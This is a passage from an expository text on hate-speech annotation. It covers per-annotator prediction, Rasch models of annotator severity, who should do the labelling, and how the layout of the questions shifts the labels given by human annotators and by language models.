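Predicting each annotator's label separately took almost no extra computing time and slightly improved the F1 score, although the shared model found less of the hate. The variance of the predictions also shows how much the annotators would probably disagree. If 12 of the 18 predictions are "yes", the variance is (12 × 6) / 18², or 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. On average, the variance was 0.17 when the majority prediction was wrong and 0.05 when it was right, so a platform could send high-variance cases to a moderator.

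The main difficulty is collecting the data, since each annotator has to label many texts. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, some of whom had given fewer than 100 labels, the shared model beat the majority-label classifier on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, it beat that classifier on four, though by small margins. This method would not suit a typical crowdsourced dataset, in which hundreds of people label a few dozen texts each.

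A majority vote over the predictions can also discard minority views again. Every annotator who had seen the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but the shared model predicted that only eight of the 18 annotators would, so its majority answer was "not hate". A platform would have to use the individual predictions to benefit from the method. For offence, it could base each user's predictions on annotators with similar reactions, but it would first need to know something about that user's reactions.

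### Separating a text's hatefulness from an annotator's strictness

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, use differences between annotators to correct the score of each text. Their method comes from educational testing, where an examinee's mark depends partly on how strict the examiner is. Annotators answer ten questions about each comment, covering respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and so on. A Rasch model then estimates how hateful the comment is:

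log(p(k) / p(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

Here p(k) is the probability that an annotator gives answer k, and p(k − 1) is the probability of the next milder answer. θ is the comment's hatefulness. δ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for "Does this call for genocide?" than for "Is this disrespectful?" because a comment has to be more extreme to get a "yes". α is the annotator's severity, and τ(k) is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k.

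"Severity" is a confusing name. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that annotators with higher severity are less likely to find signs of hate in a comment.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a τ of 0, the polite post has a hatefulness of 0, and the crude one has a hatefulness of 2. Ana calls things hateful more readily (α = −1) than Ben does (α = 1). For Ana and the polite post, the formula gives 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the probability of a "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%.

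| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polite post | 62% | 18% |
| Crude post | 92% | 62% |

Ben is as likely to say "yes" to the crude post as Ana is to the polite one. Researchers see only the answers, so they fit the model by finding the values that make those answers most likely. Suppose half of a group of annotators like Ben say "yes" to one post, and half of a group like Ana say "yes" to another. The first post's estimated hatefulness is 1.5 and the second's is −0.5, although both got the same share of "yes" answers.

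To estimate each annotator's severity, the model needs annotators to label some of the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each person 20 new comments and six from a common reference set, and four people labelled each new comment. If someone keeps answering "no" to reference comments that most others call hateful, the model raises its estimate of that person's severity. Like best-worst scaling, this prevents people's different thresholds from distorting the scores, but annotators don't have to compare texts directly.

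The method is expensive. Annotators earned $7 for labelling 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. At that rate, having 11,143 annotators label 50,070 comments would have cost about $78,000. The method also assumes that each comment has a single level of hatefulness, which perspectivists would dispute, and that a single number can describe an annotator's strictness. The second assumption doesn't fit the finding by Sap and colleagues that traditional raters were harsher than others on swearing but more lenient on anti-Black posts. The model also can't correct a prejudice that all the annotators share.

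Sachdeva and Boudol found similar limits when they used the method on nine language models. The models ranked comments in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.92, but they needed much stronger evidence than people did before saying that a comment dehumanised a group or supported violence. Their strictness also varied with the group the comment targeted, and a single severity score would hide these differences.

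The ten answers are more useful than the final score for separating hate from offence. The scale that Kennedy and colleagues started from puts biased statements at level 1 and hostility (such as slurs, profanity or insults aimed at a group) at level 2. The crude post would therefore probably score higher than the polite one, even though both express the same prejudice. Anyone who uses only the score is again mixing crude wording with hate.

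### Who should annotate?

Cercas Curry and colleagues advise recruiting people with relevant experience, or else letting annotators say when they lack it. Khurana and colleagues also consider it vital to include members of the targeted groups, who are more likely to notice subtle attacks.

An ordinary crowd of workers will rarely include enough people with the relevant experience. If a tenth of the workers have it and three workers label each text, experienced workers will form a majority on only about 3% of texts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own lives and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. They warn that a majority vote would usually override such annotators.

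Targeted recruitment is difficult. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that researchers probably can't find annotators able to recognise every case, or even know which characteristics those annotators should have. *AfriHate* couldn't find annotators for its languages on the usual crowdsourcing platforms, so it trained native speakers, with only three for some languages. Speaking the language may not be enough, because a word's meaning can vary by region. The Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

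Researchers also need to know which group a text targets before they can send it to annotators from that group, which adds another round of labelling. To find these annotators, researchers have to ask people about their religion, sexuality or health, and then pay them to read attacks on people like themselves. These are good reasons to send these annotators only texts that seem to refer to their group.

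Letting people say that they lack experience is cheaper, but someone who doesn't know a coded insult may not realise they have missed it. Some workers may also use the option to skip difficult texts. Kern and colleagues cite research showing that survey respondents give wrong answers when doing so shortens the questionnaire. Researchers could reduce the temptation by paying the same for every text and having those who opt out still answer the other questions.

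Hate and offence may need separate groups of annotators. Cercas Curry and colleagues think a few people who know the stereotypes should decide whether the post about Ruritanians is hateful. To learn how many readers it offends, researchers need a larger sample of its likely readers, including those who know nothing about Ruritania.

### How the layout of the questions changes the answers

Even with two separate labels, annotators' answers depend on how the questions are presented. The table shows the results of Kern and colleagues' experiment for each layout. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets in one randomly assigned layout, and could mark a tweet as hateful, offensive, both or neither.

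| Layout | Offensive | Hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate, then offence, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offence, then hate, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate for all tweets, then offence for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offence for all tweets, then hate for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators used each label least often when both were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that some annotators ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the labels together made them think too hard about the difference. If people ticked only one box, this layout partly turned the separate labels back into exclusive classes, and the crude post about Ruritanians would be labelled "hateful" but not "offensive".

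The definitions may have contributed, because they described offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". An annotator who followed this literally could never have chosen both labels, yet the tutorial included a tweet that was supposed to be both.

When annotators labelled all the tweets for one quality before starting on the other, they used each label less if it came second. The difference was larger for offence (54.4% when second, 59.0% when first) than for hate (31.8% and 33.5%). Kern and colleagues suspect that people were tired or bored by the second round, but they didn't test this. The layout had a fairly small effect on classifiers trained on the answers. Balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on positive and negative texts, ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offence and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate. No layout was clearly best. Separate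 screens avoid the one-box problem, but they raise the number of screens from 50 to 100.

In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, asking language models for both labels in one prompt raised the share of tweets they labelled offensive by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with separate prompts. By contrast, putting both labels on one screen had lowered the share for human annotators by 6.0 points.

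These figures overstate the contrast. The models' 2.7-point increase comes from prompts that asked about offence first, whereas the screen for people listed hate first. When prompts asked about hate first, the increase was only 1.1 points. The effect also varied between models by about as much as its average size, so it may have been absent or reversed in some of them. Giving a model six tweets at once had a larger average effect, lowering the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points. The share labelled hateful rose in three models and fell in four.

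Researchers therefore can't assume that a layout tested on people will work the same way for a model, or that one model's results will apply to another. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts within a dataset, and Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two with the model that will do the labelling. A team with six annotators per text could give half of them one layout and half the other, then publish both sets of labels. Each layout would have only three labels per text, but users of the dataset could see how much the hate and offence labels depend on the layout.
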